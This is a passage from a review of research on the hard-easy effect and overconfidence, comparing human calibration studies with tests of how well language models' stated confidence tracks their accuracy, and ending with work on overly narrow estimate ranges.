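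Griffin and Tversky also asked people to compare US states by population, voting rate and level of education. People got 68%, 51% and 49% right, respectively, and were overconfident. Juslin and colleagues thought this proved little, because a half-range scale runs from 50% to 100%, so people who get 50% right can err only towards overconfidence. They wrote that one could similarly demonstrate a bias towards underconfidence by repeatedly giving people questions that nearly everyone gets right.

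By 1998, enough studies existed to compare the two kinds of question directly. Juslin and colleagues collected 130 sets of results on two-option general-knowledge questions. In 35 of them, the researchers had defined a population, such as all the countries in the world, and drawn the items for their questions from it at random.

| | Selected questions (95 sets) | Random questions (35 sets) |
|---|---|---|
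| Mean confidence | 73% | 73% |
| Share right | 64% | 72% |
| Overconfidence | 9 points | 1 point |
| Overconfidence on hard sets, both 65% right | 10 points | 5 points |

People were equally confident on selected and randomly sampled questions, but they got fewer of the selected ones right. This fits the idea that selection fills a test with exceptions people don't expect. The last row compares hard sets with the same accuracy, and overconfidence is still half as large in the randomly sampled sets, which answers Griffin and Tversky's objection at least in part. But those sets still show 5 points of overconfidence, with a margin of error of about 2, so selection can't be the whole explanation. There is also reason for some caution, because the studies differed in many other ways and 17 of the 35 random sets came from Juslin's own laboratory.

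Sieck (2007) cites another result that supports the question-selection explanation. When researchers gave people feedback on a few especially tough questions at the start of a test, overconfidence on the rest fell, presumably because people then expected more tricks. Sieck nevertheless agrees with Griffin and Tversky, and with Harvey, that selection is an incomplete explanation.

### Strength and weight of evidence

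Griffin and Tversky themselves thought that people make a real mistake with evidence. Tversky (1990), in *Decision Under Conflict*, distinguishes the strength of evidence, or how extreme it is, from its weight, or how much one should rely on it. In a letter of recommendation, strength is the warmth of the praise and weight is the credibility of the writer. In a sample, strength is the proportion and weight is the number of cases. He argued that people attend mainly to strength, so they are overconfident when strength is high and weight is low, and underconfident when strength is low and weight is high.

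Suppose a coin lands on one side 60% of the time, and the task is to judge whether that side is heads. Before the first toss, the favored side is equally likely to be heads or tails.

| Tosses | Heads | Strength (share of heads) | Correct probability that the coin favours heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 100% | 77% |
| 17 | 10 | 59% | 77% |
| 60 | 36 | 60% | 99% |

The correct answer depends only on the lead of heads over tails. Each extra head multiplies the odds by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5, so a lead of three always gives odds of about 3.4 to 1. A person who judges by the share of heads would be most confident after three tosses, when the evidence is weak, and not nearly confident enough after sixty.

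Tversky reports that people in experiments with samples overestimated the probability when the proportion was high and the sample small, and underestimated it when the proportion was moderate and the sample large. He used this to explain why some studies had found people too cautious and others too bold, a contradiction that Erev and colleagues would later put down to random error. The studies that found people too cautious, by the psychologist Ward Edwards and others, typically used large samples of moderate strength, while those that found people too bold used fairly strong effects in small samples.

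In another study, people predicted their own choices in a series of prisoner's dilemma games and the choices of someone they had just met briefly. In these games, each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. People were overconfident about the other person and slightly underconfident about themselves. A short meeting can leave a vivid impression while giving little evidence about what someone will do.

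In the final report of the same project, also called *Decision Under Conflict*, Tversky (1992) extended the idea to the difficulty of general-knowledge questions. He suggested that people base their confidence on the balance of arguments for and against each answer, and give too little weight to how reliable those arguments are. On a hard question, a person may have a clear impression that has almost nothing to do with the right answer. For example, many people have a definite image of a US state, but that image may be a poor guide to how many of its residents vote.

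The experiments with samples are harder to explain away than the ones with general knowledge, because researchers can calculate the correct probability, which rules out misleading questions. Random error alone should also produce the same average confidence for 3 heads out of 3 as for 10 out of 17, since both samples imply the same probability. The findings about coins may not carry over to general knowledge, because nobody has a good way to measure the strength and weight of what a person half remembers about Bonn. Tversky admitted that everyday evidence often doesn't separate neatly into strength and weight.

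### Vanity and one-sided thinking

Some psychologists have suggested that people overrate their answers because feeling knowledgeable is pleasant. If so, giving people a reason to be accurate should reduce overconfidence, but mostly it hasn't. Perceptronics' *The Psychology of Confidence* (1983), a report for the US Navy's research office, reviewed attempts to reduce overconfidence and found that higher stakes made no difference. In one of Tversky's experiments, some students played for money and knew that both overconfidence and underconfidence would reduce their winnings. They got 47% of the answers right at 60% confidence, while unpaid students got 43% right at 53% confidence.

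Gigerenzer and colleagues tried offering a prize of 20 marks or a bottle of champagne to the best performer in each group. They also warned half of the students about overconfidence. The warning had no detectable effect on average confidence. The prize made students who had not been warned more confident, but no more accurate.

Another result from that experiment counts against vanity as the explanation. After every 50 questions, the students estimated how many they had got right. Their estimates were too low by about one answer on average for the general-knowledge questions, even though they had been overconfident about the individual answers, and too low by about nine for the city questions. People who wanted to feel knowledgeable would surely inflate the total as well. Gigerenzer and colleagues think a single question makes people think about cities, while estimating a total makes them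 think about how they usually do on tests. Tversky thought strength and weight could also explain the discrepancy.

Even without vanity, people might be overconfident because they look mainly for reasons that support the answer they have chosen. This fits the earlier finding by Koriat and colleagues that writing down reasons against an answer reduces overconfidence. But it does not easily explain why people are underconfident on easy questions. Juslin and colleagues ask whether people are supposed to switch from looking for supporting reasons to looking for opposing ones once they get more than 75% right. Vanity does not easily explain this underconfidence either, since it gives people no reason to underrate themselves. Juslin and colleagues allow that self-serving bias may affect other tasks, such as comparing one's own intelligence with other people's.

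### What is left after the corrections

Klayman, Soll and colleagues (1999), in *Overconfidence*, set out to separate real psychological effects from statistically inevitable ones. They divided the answers in two, using one part to measure how hard a topic was and the other to measure overconfidence, so that a lucky run would not affect both measurements. When they did this for eight general-knowledge topics, the hard-easy effect was no longer statistically significant.

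Juslin and colleagues applied the same method to the 17 random sets from their own laboratory. They also estimated how much random error people make when using the scale and subtracted the part of the hard-easy effect that this error would produce.

| Correction | Change in overconfidence when accuracy rises by 10 points |
|---|---|
| None | −6.3 points |
| For errors near the ends of the scale | −4.1 points |
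| For luck counting twice | −4.2 points |
| For both | −2.0 points |

Juslin and colleagues call the remaining effect modest, and it is not statistically different from zero. The 95% interval on the last figure runs from −4.7 to +0.7, so the data are compatible with no effect and also with most of the original one. They also warn that each correction relies on assumptions and that mistakes can add up when researchers combine corrections. Still, a large part of the classic hard-easy effect seems to come from how researchers measured it.

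Overconfidence in general depends on how the question is asked. In "Overconfidence: It Depends on How, What, and Whom You Ask", Klayman and colleagues found that people who must give a range for an unknown quantity are much more overconfident than people who choose between two answers.

Ranges that are too narrow are a sign of overprecision, which Moore and Healy found to be the most persistent of their three kinds of overconfidence. Don Moore later argued in *Overprecision Is a Property of Thinking Systems* (2023) that people are too certain because they fail to consider all the ways they could be wrong. If an answer could be wrong in ten ways and a person has thought of three, the other seven don't lower that person's confidence. This explanation doesn't depend on vanity or anything peculiar to human psychology, so Moore expected artificial systems to be overprecise too.

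Moore's argument fits hard questions well, because there are often more ways to get them wrong. It doesn't obviously explain why people are underconfident on easy questions. Random error is still the better candidate for explaining that underconfidence.

### What to expect from a judge with no motives

A judge can show a hard-easy effect without any motive to misjudge, and perhaps without reasoning badly. *Confidence Biases and Learning among Intuitive Bayesians* (Levy-Garboua, Askari and Gazel, 2015) reports an experiment in which people played a double-or-quits game that got progressively harder. On average, they learned to be overconfident faster than they learned how able they were. The paper reproduced this result with a model of a player who updates beliefs by the rules of probability but is poor at telling one level of difficulty from another. The model also produced the hard-easy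 effect.

Michael and colleagues, including Moore, saw two possibilities for language models. If human overconfidence comes from motives, models might be better calibrated than people. If it comes from a noisy link between confidence and accuracy, models should make the same errors. The first possibility is hard to test, because an overconfident model might have learned overconfidence from people who had motives. A well-calibrated model would be more informative, though its developers might have trained it to be well calibrated.

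If random error explains the hard-easy effect, the effect should be smaller in models whose confidence follows their accuracy more closely. The best test uses questions whose true probabilities the researcher knows in advance, so that luck in the model's answers doesn't affect the measure of difficulty. Errors near the ends of the scale can still affect the result.

If question selection is the main cause, overconfidence should depend more on how the questions were chosen than on how hard they are. On this account, a model learns its cues from text, so it should be well calibrated on questions drawn at random from the subjects that text covers. It should be overconfident on a benchmark whose makers kept only the questions that earlier models got wrong, because those are questions on which the cues mislead. To test this, a researcher would have to compare random and selected questions on which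 the model is equally accurate, as Juslin and colleagues did for people.

Testing the strength-and-weight explanation requires a different experiment, in which the evidence in the prompt varies in one and not the other. A model that makes the human mistake would be more confident after 3 heads out of 3 than after 10 out of 17. A model that works out the odds would give the same probability in both cases. But it might still make the mistake with evidence it can't reduce to a calculation, such as a warm recommendation letter from an unreliable writer.

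Finally, if Moore is right, a model should be most overconfident on questions with many ways to be wrong, and less so after it has listed some of them. His argument doesn't explain the substantial underconfidence that Michael and colleagues found on easy tests, so overlooking ways to be wrong can't be the only thing affecting the models' confidence.

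## Language models on hard and easy questions

Language models released in 2024 and 2025 show a clear hard-easy effect. The most direct evidence comes from Michael and colleagues, who tested 11 models on five existing question sets and on LifeEval, a task they designed so that the true chance of being right is known. LifeEval avoids two of the problems that made the human results hard to interpret, because lucky answers don't affect its scores and nobody picked its questions for being misleading.

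### Eleven models on six question sets

Michael and colleagues registered their analysis plan before running the study. They tested five reasoning models (DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-o3, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4) and six that they call chat models (DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 3 and two sizes of Llama 3.1). On most question sets, the prompt asked for brief reasoning, an answer and a probability from 0 to 1. On multiple-choice questions, the models gave a probability for every option. The researchers kept only the questions that all 11 models answered in a usable form.

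Overall, the models were 88% confident and got 79% of the answers right. These averages depend on how much weight each question set gets. If all six count equally, the paper's results for individual models average about 80% confidence and 73% accuracy, a similar gap. The table gives the average of the 11 models on each set, which is more informative than the overall averages.

| Question set | Task | Share right | Mean confidence | Overconfidence (points) |
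|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSAT-AR | Logic puzzles from a law school admission test | 59% | 84% | +25 |
| BoolQ | True-or-false trivia | 82% | 92% | +10 |
| SAT-EN | Questions about a reading passage | 94% | 82% | −12 |
| SciQ | Science trivia | 96% | 91% | −5 |
| HaluEval | Judging answers written in advance | 52% | 69% | +17 |
| LifeEval | Predicting age at death | 53% | 61% | +7 |

The first four rows look like the human pattern, with overconfidence on the harder sets and underconfidence on the easier ones. But difficulty can't be the only cause, because the models scored about the same on SAT-EN and SciQ yet were much more underconfident on SAT-EN. HaluEval's 52% reflects the test's design rather than its difficulty, because the prompt presents a ready-made answer as the model's own, and half of those answers are deliberately false.

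The logic puzzles make a cleaner comparison, because the same 86 questions were easy for some models and hard for others. DeepSeek-R1, GPT-o3 and the two Gemini models got about 96% right at an average confidence of 94%. The other seven got 37% right at an average confidence of 78%. The two groups therefore differed by 59 points in accuracy but only 16 points in confidence. The larger Llama model had an average confidence of 90% and got 38% right.

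### How LifeEval works

LifeEval keeps the type of question the same and changes only how hard it is. Each question has four steps:

1. The prompt describes a person by sex and by an age they have already reached, for example an American man who has lived at least 25 years.
2. The model guesses how old the person will be when he dies, say 78.
3. The model states the probability that this guess is within a certain distance of the truth, which is 1, 5, 10 or 20 years depending on the question.
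4. The researchers calculate the actual probability from the US Social Security Administration's life tables, which give the chance of dying at each age.

For a guess of 78 and a distance of 5 years, the calculation adds up the chances that a man who has reached 25 will die at 73, at 74, and so on up to 83. In symbols, for a guess *k* and a distance *r*:

p = sum of Sᵢ × qᵢ, for every age i from k − r to k + r

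Here Sᵢ is the chance that the person lives to age *i*, and qᵢ is the chance that someone who reaches age *i* dies at that age. A distance of one year covers only three ages, so even the best guess will probably miss, while a distance of 20 years covers 41 ages and usually includes the true age at death.

Michael and colleagues define a question's difficulty as 1 minus the chance that the best possible guess is correct. Always making that guess would give an average accuracy of 56.8%. Ten of the models scored between 53% and 55%, and the smaller Llama model scored 48%. Nearly all the models therefore guessed about as well as possible, and they differed mainly in how confident they were.

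At a distance of one year, the models stated an average probability of 34.2%, but the true probability was 9.6%. At 20 years, they stated 80.5%, and the true probability was 92.0%. The true probability rose by 82 percentage points from the hardest questions to the easiest, while the stated probability rose by only 46.

### A number for the hard-easy effect

Michael and colleagues summarise each model with a regression coefficient, the number of points by which overconfidence grows for each point of added difficulty. A coefficient of 0 means the model's confidence falls as fast as its chance of success, and 1 means it states the same confidence however hard the question is. If confidence rises by *b* points for every point of accuracy, as in the earlier section, the coefficient is roughly 1 − *b*. The averages for one year and 20 years give *b* = 46/82, or 0.56, so the coefficient is about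 0.44.

The coefficient was 0.168 on average for the reasoning models and 0.732 for the chat models, with a wide spread in both groups.

| Model | Type | Coefficient | Mean confidence | Answers that clearly used life-table figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning | 0.053 | 57% | 72% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Reasoning | 0.092 | 53% | 71% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Reasoning | 0.180 | 53% | under 1% |
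| GPT-o3 | Reasoning | 0.189 | 54% | 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Chat | 0.192 | 64% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Reasoning | 0.327 | 50% | under 1% |
| GPT-4o | Chat | 0.604 | 60% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Chat | 0.782 | 64% | under 1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Chat | 0.874 | 72% | 7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Chat | 0.941 | 60% | 10% |
| Claude Haiku 3 | Chat | 0.996 | 80% | 0% |

Claude Haiku 3 is close to the imaginary judge who gives the same number every time, since its confidence averaged 80% and hardly changed with difficulty. A model's average confidence doesn't show how much it adjusts to difficulty. GPT-4o and the smaller Llama model both averaged 60%, but GPT-4o adjusted far more. The correlation between stated confidence and the true probability averaged 0.94 for the reasoning models and 0.48 for the chat models.

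The comparison can't show whether writing out a long chain of thought makes a model more sensitive to difficulty, because the reasoning models also differ from the chat models in age, size and training. And Gemini 2.5 Flash, which Michael and colleagues class as a chat model, did as well as the reasoning models both here and on the logic puzzles.

The last column of the table gives another reason for doubt. The life tables are public, so models may have seen them in training. Michael and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 check all 8,261 explanations for specific figures from the tables, and it found clear evidence of them in 22%. These explanations were concentrated in DeepSeek-R1, GPT-o3 and the two Gemini models, which are among the models with the lowest coefficients. Recalling the tables is a good way to answer, but it makes LifeEval a poor guide to how those models would handle uncertainty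 when they have no memorized figures to use.

When the researchers kept only the answers with no sign of the tables, the averages barely changed, to 0.197 and 0.728. However, only 35 to 45 answers remained for each of DeepSeek-R1, GPT-o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and GPT-o3's coefficient rose to 0.412. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4 provide better evidence because they hardly ever used the tables and still had coefficients of 0.177 and 0.264 on the remaining answers. A model could also have used the tables without mentioning them, which this check would miss.

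### Which explanations survive LifeEval

Several explanations of the human hard-easy effect don't apply to LifeEval. Luck can't make a question look easy, because the score is a probability from a table. The questions cover combinations of age, sex and distance, so they are not a selection of exceptional cases. The difficulty isn't hidden either, since the prompt states the distance.

Random error probably accounts for some of the effect, because the true probabilities of 9.6% and 92.0% are near the ends of the scale, where errors have more room to go towards the middle. But small errors would not turn 10% into 34%. Also, every model except GPT-o3 ran at temperature 0, which makes a model pick its most probable next token each time. Asking again would have given almost the same numbers, so averaging repeated answers would not remove the error. For most of the chat models, the main problem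 seems to be a weak link between confidence and difficulty. Juslin and colleagues said this weak link still needs an explanation after researchers have allowed for measurement error.

### Does low sensitivity contradict the hard-easy effect?

Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, reached the seemingly opposite conclusion that models are less sensitive to difficulty than people are. They gave GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology at high school, college and expert level. They put ten questions in each prompt to match an earlier study of people by Moore and Healy.

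The models were overconfident on expert questions and close to calibrated, or underconfident, on the easiest ones. Their confidence changed little between easy and hard questions. The clearest case is Llama 3 8B, one of the additional models in the study. When asked how many of ten questions it had answered correctly, it was 86% confident on high school biology and got 74% right. On expert biology, it was 84% confident and got 29% right.

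The two findings agree because the hard-easy effect is a failure to adjust confidence enough for difficulty. The effect is stronger in a model that adjusts less, and strongest in one that doesn't adjust at all. The name is confusing because it suggests a judge who reacts to difficulty.

Whether models really are less sensitive than people is harder to establish. Xu and colleagues could not obtain Moore and Healy's original questions, so they compared models on one set of questions with people on another. LifeEval has no human sample. The general-knowledge results from Juslin and colleagues allow a rough comparison. In those results, people's overconfidence fell by 6.3 points for every 10-point rise in accuracy, which corresponds to a coefficient of 0.63. Correcting for luck, which LifeEval doesn't have, lowers it to 0.42. By this measure, the chat models were less sensitive than people and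 the reasoning models more so, but the tasks and response scales differed too much to put much confidence in the ranking.

### People and models on the same questions

Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, recruited a matched human sample. They used an algorithm to turn facts from Wikidata, a database linked to Wikipedia, into 10,000 yes-or-no questions that require some reasoning. Five models answered the questions, and people recruited online each answered ten from a subset of 2,000.

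| | Share right | Mean confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 35% | 94% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 61% | 94% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63% | 86% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 94% |
| GPT-o1 | 73% | 95% |
| People | 66% | 70% |

People were overconfident by only 4 points, while the models were overconfident by 22 to 59. GPT-3.5 was as confident as GPT-4o but did worse than a coin flip, which suggests that many of the questions misled it.

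People and models were similarly accurate on the answers they were surest of, but differed on the rest. When people were certain, they were right 81% of the time, about as often as GPT-4o. When people said 50%, their most common response, they were right 54% of the time. The models rarely gave such low numbers. When confidence fell by 10 points, accuracy fell by more than 25 points for GPT-4o and GPT-o1, compared with about 5 points for people.

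That slope is steep because the models' confidence stayed within a narrow range of high numbers while their accuracy varied widely, not because the models were more sensitive to difficulty. The paper's statistics imply that GPT-4o was only about 3 points more confident when it was right than when it was wrong. Most people would find 85% from GPT-4o reassuring, though a reader who knew about this small gap could treat it as a warning.

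People and models also find different questions hard. In this study, the correlation between the average confidence of people and of models on a question was only 0.08. In *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?*, Bao, Cui and colleagues (2026) measured the difficulty of competition mathematics problems by the share of eight open models that failed them. This share correlated with human-based difficulty ratings at 0.35 on one set of problems and 0.54 on another. Giving people and models the same questions therefore doesn't ensure that the questions are equally hard for both. Sun and colleagues' comparison is useful mainly because people, GPT-4o and the Llama models also had similar accuracy.

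### Quiz players against models

Trivia tournaments provide another way to compare people and models. *GRACE* (Sung, Fleisig and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark built from 243 quiz questions, each a series of clues that start obscure and become easier. Contestants may interrupt at any point. They gain 10 points for a correct answer and lose 5 for a wrong one, so a good player interrupts as soon as they are confident enough. Researchers can therefore track how confidence changes as a single question gets easier.

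Seventeen teams of experienced players took part in 93 matches, 55 of them against GPT-4, GPT-4o or a small model from Mistral. The GPT models interrupted with wrong answers far more often than the human teams, and all three models were worst early in the question, when the clues were still hard. The best quarter of the human teams had more than twice the best model's rate of correct interruptions.

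Knowledge doesn't explain the whole difference. Sung and colleagues also asked 15 players to write down a guess after every clue and say whether they would interrupt. For most of each question, most of these players guessed correctly less often than the GPT models. But when their guess was right, players were usually more than 50% likely to interrupt, while the models stayed below 45%. As more clues appeared, players with a correct guess became more likely to answer, while models became less likely to. The models were overconfident when wrong and underconfident when right, so their confidence distinguished poorly between right and wrong guesses, in addition to being off on average.

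Some of the models' wrong answers were also strange. Given clues to Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations*, models answered "Fermat's Little Theorem" and *The Lion, the Witch and the Wardrobe*, which were further off than any human player's answer.

Two features of the design favour the human players. The question writers could see GPT-3.5's guess and confidence after each sentence, and they had instructions to keep the guess wrong until near the end, so they selected clues that mislead language models but are fair to people. Gigerenzer and colleagues saw the same selection problem in general-knowledge tests, but here it affects only the models. The models also never stated their confidence in the live matches. Instead, the researchers made a model interrupt when its token probability passed a threshold, which they had set using older and easier questions. That threshold may partly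 explain why the models interrupted too early.

Sung and colleagues collected the models' stated confidence separately, and it was also poorly calibrated. Expected calibration error was 0.22 for GPT-4o, 0.26 for GPT-4 and 0.78 for the Mistral model. GPT-4o's stated confidence was still better calibrated than its token probabilities, which had an error of 0.35. The players have no equivalent figure because they only decided whether to interrupt.

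### Confidence that depends on a persona

Xu and colleagues also tested whether confidence changes when a model plays a role. They asked models to answer as an expert in the subject, as a layman or as a randomly chosen person, and separately to estimate how many of ten questions a person in that role would get right. The models gave higher estimates for experts and lower estimates for laymen, but their own accuracy stayed about the same in every role.

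The experiment is weaker evidence against the models than it sounds. To get the estimate, the researchers described someone called A, for instance an expert in physics, and asked how many questions A could answer. A higher estimate for an expert is sensible, because a real expert would do better than a layman. The mismatch arises because the researchers compared this estimate with the score of a model that was only role-playing an expert.

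A second version avoids this problem by telling the model that it is, for example, a woman aged 40 to 54, and asking how many questions it can answer itself. Llama 3 70B and Claude 3 Sonnet were underconfident in all these roles. Both stated lower confidence as women than as men, and lower confidence as people under 25 or over 54 than as people aged 25 to 54. GPT-4o's confidence hardly varied. The paper is inconsistent about race, describing Asian personas as the most confident in the introduction but among the least confident in the conclusion.

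Imitation is a more natural explanation for these shifts than random error, since human writing contains stereotypes about who is confident. Random error can't explain them, because it would not lower women's confidence and leave men's unchanged. Post-training could also have contributed, which the experiment can't rule out because it didn't include base models.

### Asking for confidence without an answer

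The same paper proposes a remedy called answer-free confidence estimation. The model is given ten questions and estimates how many it could answer correctly, without answering any. It then answers them in a separate prompt. Compared with asking for an answer and a confidence together, this reduced expected calibration error from 0.23 to 0.13 for GPT-4o, from 0.33 to 0.14 for Claude 3 Sonnet and from 0.27 to 0.15 for Llama 3 70B, averaged over the nine combinations of subject and level.

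The improvement seems to have come from leaving out the answers, not from asking for a total instead of a probability for each question. When the models answered all ten questions and then estimated their score, they remained very overconfident.

The method made GPT-4o more sensitive to difficulty, but it mostly lowered the confidence of Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B on all questions, and their confidence still varied fairly little with difficulty. On college biology, where Llama 3 70B gets 90% right, its calibration error rose from 0.01 to 0.17 because it became underconfident. These two models resemble the people in the early training experiments who learned to state lower numbers without learning which answers to doubt.

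### Models from 2026

Newer models still show the hard-easy effect, but less uniformly than older ones. None of the 2026 studies below controls difficulty as carefully as LifeEval does, so they can't show how much the coefficient has changed.

On easy questions, several newer models are underconfident. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) gave six models a simple quiz about reading charts. Claude Fable 5 got 97% right at 89% confidence, and models from Alibaba, Meta and xAI were underconfident by smaller amounts. GPT-5.6-sol also got 97% right, but at 98% confidence. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 84% right, also at 98% confidence. In a second test, models had to find facts in a folder of financial documents. Accuracy fell from 100% on questions that needed two linked facts to between 55% and 86% on those that needed five. According to Sánchez, a model's stated confidence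 was the same whether it was right or wrong. This is a small study from a single company, and Sánchez found that some of the conclusions depended on how the answers were graded.

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, found a case where the usual pattern reverses. Their benchmark has 200 four-option questions, and 50 of them are meant to be unknowable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. These should produce the most overconfidence. Instead, the best models said 25%, the rate for random guessing, and were right more often than that. The prompt may have helped, since it told them that 25 means a random guess. Still, the result suggests that models can lower their confidence a long way when a question is obviously impossible.

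Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types of question in this benchmark, including mathematics and spatial puzzles. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small model released at about the same time, had an expected calibration error of 0.34 and was severely overconfident about spatial puzzles and about the exact wording of well-known books. The benchmark also tests the effect of reasoning more cleanly than LifeEval does, because it includes GPT-5 at three levels of reasoning effort. Expected calibration error was 0.078 at low effort, 0.067 at standard and 0.076 at high, so more reasoning made little difference to this model's calibration. The only human comparison is one volunteer, who had internet access and one minute per question. That person's calibration error, 0.053, was lower than any model's.

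*Wrong and More Confident* (2026) found that on a graduate economics exam, models could identify the very hardest tasks, but below that level their difficulty ratings barely tracked their own success. Stated confidence does carry some information beyond difficulty. In *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026), it separated right from wrong attempts with an average AUROC of 0.74 across four models and nine benchmarks, with question difficulty held constant.

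The largest recent gap between confidence and accuracy comes from research mathematics. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick 100 unsolved problems in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling, and state a probability for each. After the researchers removed problems that were already solved or badly stated, 87 remained. The model's average probability was 62%, and it settled nine of them, or 10%.

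| Stated probability | Problems | Share settled |
|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 5% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 5% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 18% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 38% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 0% |

The probabilities were far too high but still useful for ranking the problems, with an AUROC of 0.71. Khaitan and colleagues found that the model often treated a plausible first step as a nearly finished proof. Moore's theory of overprecision predicts this kind of error, because a proof can fail in many ways that can't be seen at the start.

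How the model chose the problems must account for some of the gap. A model that lists only the conjectures it rates above 50% will include many that it has overrated and leave out the ones it has underrated, so it would look overconfident even if its errors were purely random. But selection would have to be very strong to turn 10% into 62%. The test also favored the model by allowing extra time. The model had chosen problems it expected to settle in one or two sessions, and the attempts continued for almost three weeks.

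## Ranges that are too narrow, in people and in models

LifeEval gave models a range of ages and asked how likely it was to contain the true age. Most research on overprecision, one of the three kinds of overconfidence, does the reverse. The researcher fixes the probability and asks for the range, such as one you are 90% sure contains the length of the Nile. After many questions, the researcher counts how often the truth falls outside the range. A well-calibrated person's 90% ranges miss one time in ten, and their 98% ranges miss one time in fifty.

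Unlike a half-range scale, this task doesn't push an ignorant person towards overconfidence. Someone who has no idea how long the Nile is can answer "between 1 and 100,000 kilometres" and be right.

### Alpert and Raiffa's students

The best-known experiments come from a 1969 draft by Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa. Most of their participants were Harvard Business School students who already knew the basics of decision analysis. For each quantity, the students gave a median, two values enclosing a 50% range, and two extreme values. In the first experiment, the instructions for the extremes differed between subgroups:

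| Extremes requested | True values that should fall outside | True values that did |
|---|---|---|
| 98% range | 2% | 46% |
| 99.8% range | 0.2% | 40% |
| Minimum and maximum possible values | none | 47% |
| "Astonishingly" low and high values | not defined | 38% |

The instructions made little difference. People may find it hard to imagine one-in-a-thousand events, but that can't be the only reason their ranges were too narrow, because their 50% ranges were too narrow as well. In three later groups, the 50% ranges contained only about a third of the true values.

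In their 1976 review, Lichtenstein and colleagues found the same bias almost everywhere, with 20 to 50% of true values falling outside ranges meant to miss 2%. The bias persisted even when people had relevant data. In a 1973 study by Brown, participants predicted figures such as the consumer price index with years of past values in front of them. On 11 of the 14 questions, the true value fell within the range of past values, yet across all the questions, participants' 98% ranges missed the true value 42% of the time. When Hession and McCarthy urged people to check that their 50% ranges captured half the probability, most of the resulting changes made the ranges narrower.

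Practice helped more. Alpert and Raiffa gave the three later groups ten questions, explained the results, told them to "Spread Those Extreme Fractiles!" (the values at the ends of the range), and then gave them ten more questions. Other researchers ran longer courses with feedback after each session.

| | 50% ranges that held the truth, before → after | 98% ranges that missed, before → after |
|---|---|---|
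| Alpert and Raiffa, two groups | 33% → 44% | 39% → 23% |
| Alpert and Raiffa, another group | 36% → 43% | 21% → 9% |
| Schaefer and Borcherding, four sessions | 23% → 38% | 39% → 12% |
| Pickhardt and Wallace, five sessions | 39% → 49% | 32% → 20% |
| Pickhardt and Wallace, six sessions | 30% → 45% | 46% → 24% |

Practice reduced the misses by about 40% to 70%, but even the best of these groups missed more than four times as often as it should have.

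Some people do much better. Murphy and Winkler (1973), in *Subjective Probability Forecasting in the Real World*, asked two experienced forecasters in Denver to give ranges for the next high and low temperatures. Over 132 forecasts, their 50% ranges contained the actual temperature 45% of the time, and their 75% ranges contained it 73% of the time.

### Producing a range and judging one

Someone who is 90% sure that Burma has between 20 and 70 million people should give those figures when asked for a 90% range, and should say 90% when shown that range and asked for its probability. But people are far more overconfident when they have to produce the range than when they judge the probability of one they are given.

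An early sign of this came from a 1975 experiment by Seaver, von Winterfeldt and Edwards, which the 1976 review describes. When people stated the ends of a 98% range, the true value fell outside it 34% of the time. Others gave probabilities for values the experimenters had chosen, such as the chance that Canada had more than 25 million people. The true value fell outside the 98% ranges implied by those probabilities only 5% of the time. The experiment was small, with seven to nine people per group, and the chosen values may have given clues to the answers.

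In *Naïve Sampling and Format Dependence in Subjective Probability Calibration*, Hansson, Juslin and Winman (2003) made a fairer comparison by using the same ranges in both tasks. Twenty students produced 50%, 75% and 100% ranges for the populations of countries. Twenty others each saw one producer's ranges and gave the probability that each range contained the true figure. The judges were overconfident by about 10 points, significantly less than the producers. When the judges then produced their own ranges, they became about as overconfident as the first group. *Subjective Probability Intervals* (2004) reports two more experiments in which overconfidence almost disappeared when participants judged the ranges.

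Hansson and colleagues attribute the difference to how little people remember. Someone who doesn't know Burma's population might recall the populations of four other Asian countries and treat them as representative of the full spread. To judge how likely a given range is to contain Burma's population, this person counts how many of the four fall inside it. If one does, the estimate is 25%. Such estimates are often wrong in a single case but about right on average.

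Producing a range from the same four countries goes wrong in a consistent direction. The person's 100% range runs from the smallest recalled population to the largest. But Burma is as likely as any of the four to be the smallest or the largest of all five, so its population falls outside the range two times in five. In general, if the person recalls *n* countries:

chance that the truth falls outside = 2 / (n + 1)

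When a person recalls three countries, the range misses half the time. Hansson and colleagues found the same rate when they simulated the process with United Nations population figures. The person would have to recall 99 countries for the range to miss only 2% of the time.

A 50% range has the same problem. Four examples usually vary less than the whole set of countries, which reduces the share of true values inside the range from 50% to 39%. The middle of the sample is also usually off-centre, which reduces the share to 34%. The 50% ranges given by Alpert and Raiffa's untrained students contained 33% and 36% of the true values, though for different quantities.

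On this account, people report what they remember accurately, but they mistakenly treat a small sample as if it were the whole population. *The naïve intuitive statistician* (2007) develops the theory in full. Four experiments by Lindskog, Winman and Juslin (2013), two of whom had helped to develop the theory, also support it. Participants giving single best guesses sometimes chose values that they demonstrably knew to be the least likely, which is easier to explain if they were recalling a few examples than if they were consulting a complete picture of the possibilities. The results for the Swedish judges fit the theory less well. It predicts almost no overconfidence in people who judge ranges, but these judges were overconfident by about 10 points. To explain this, Hansson and colleagues suggest that judges and producers tended to recall the same countries.

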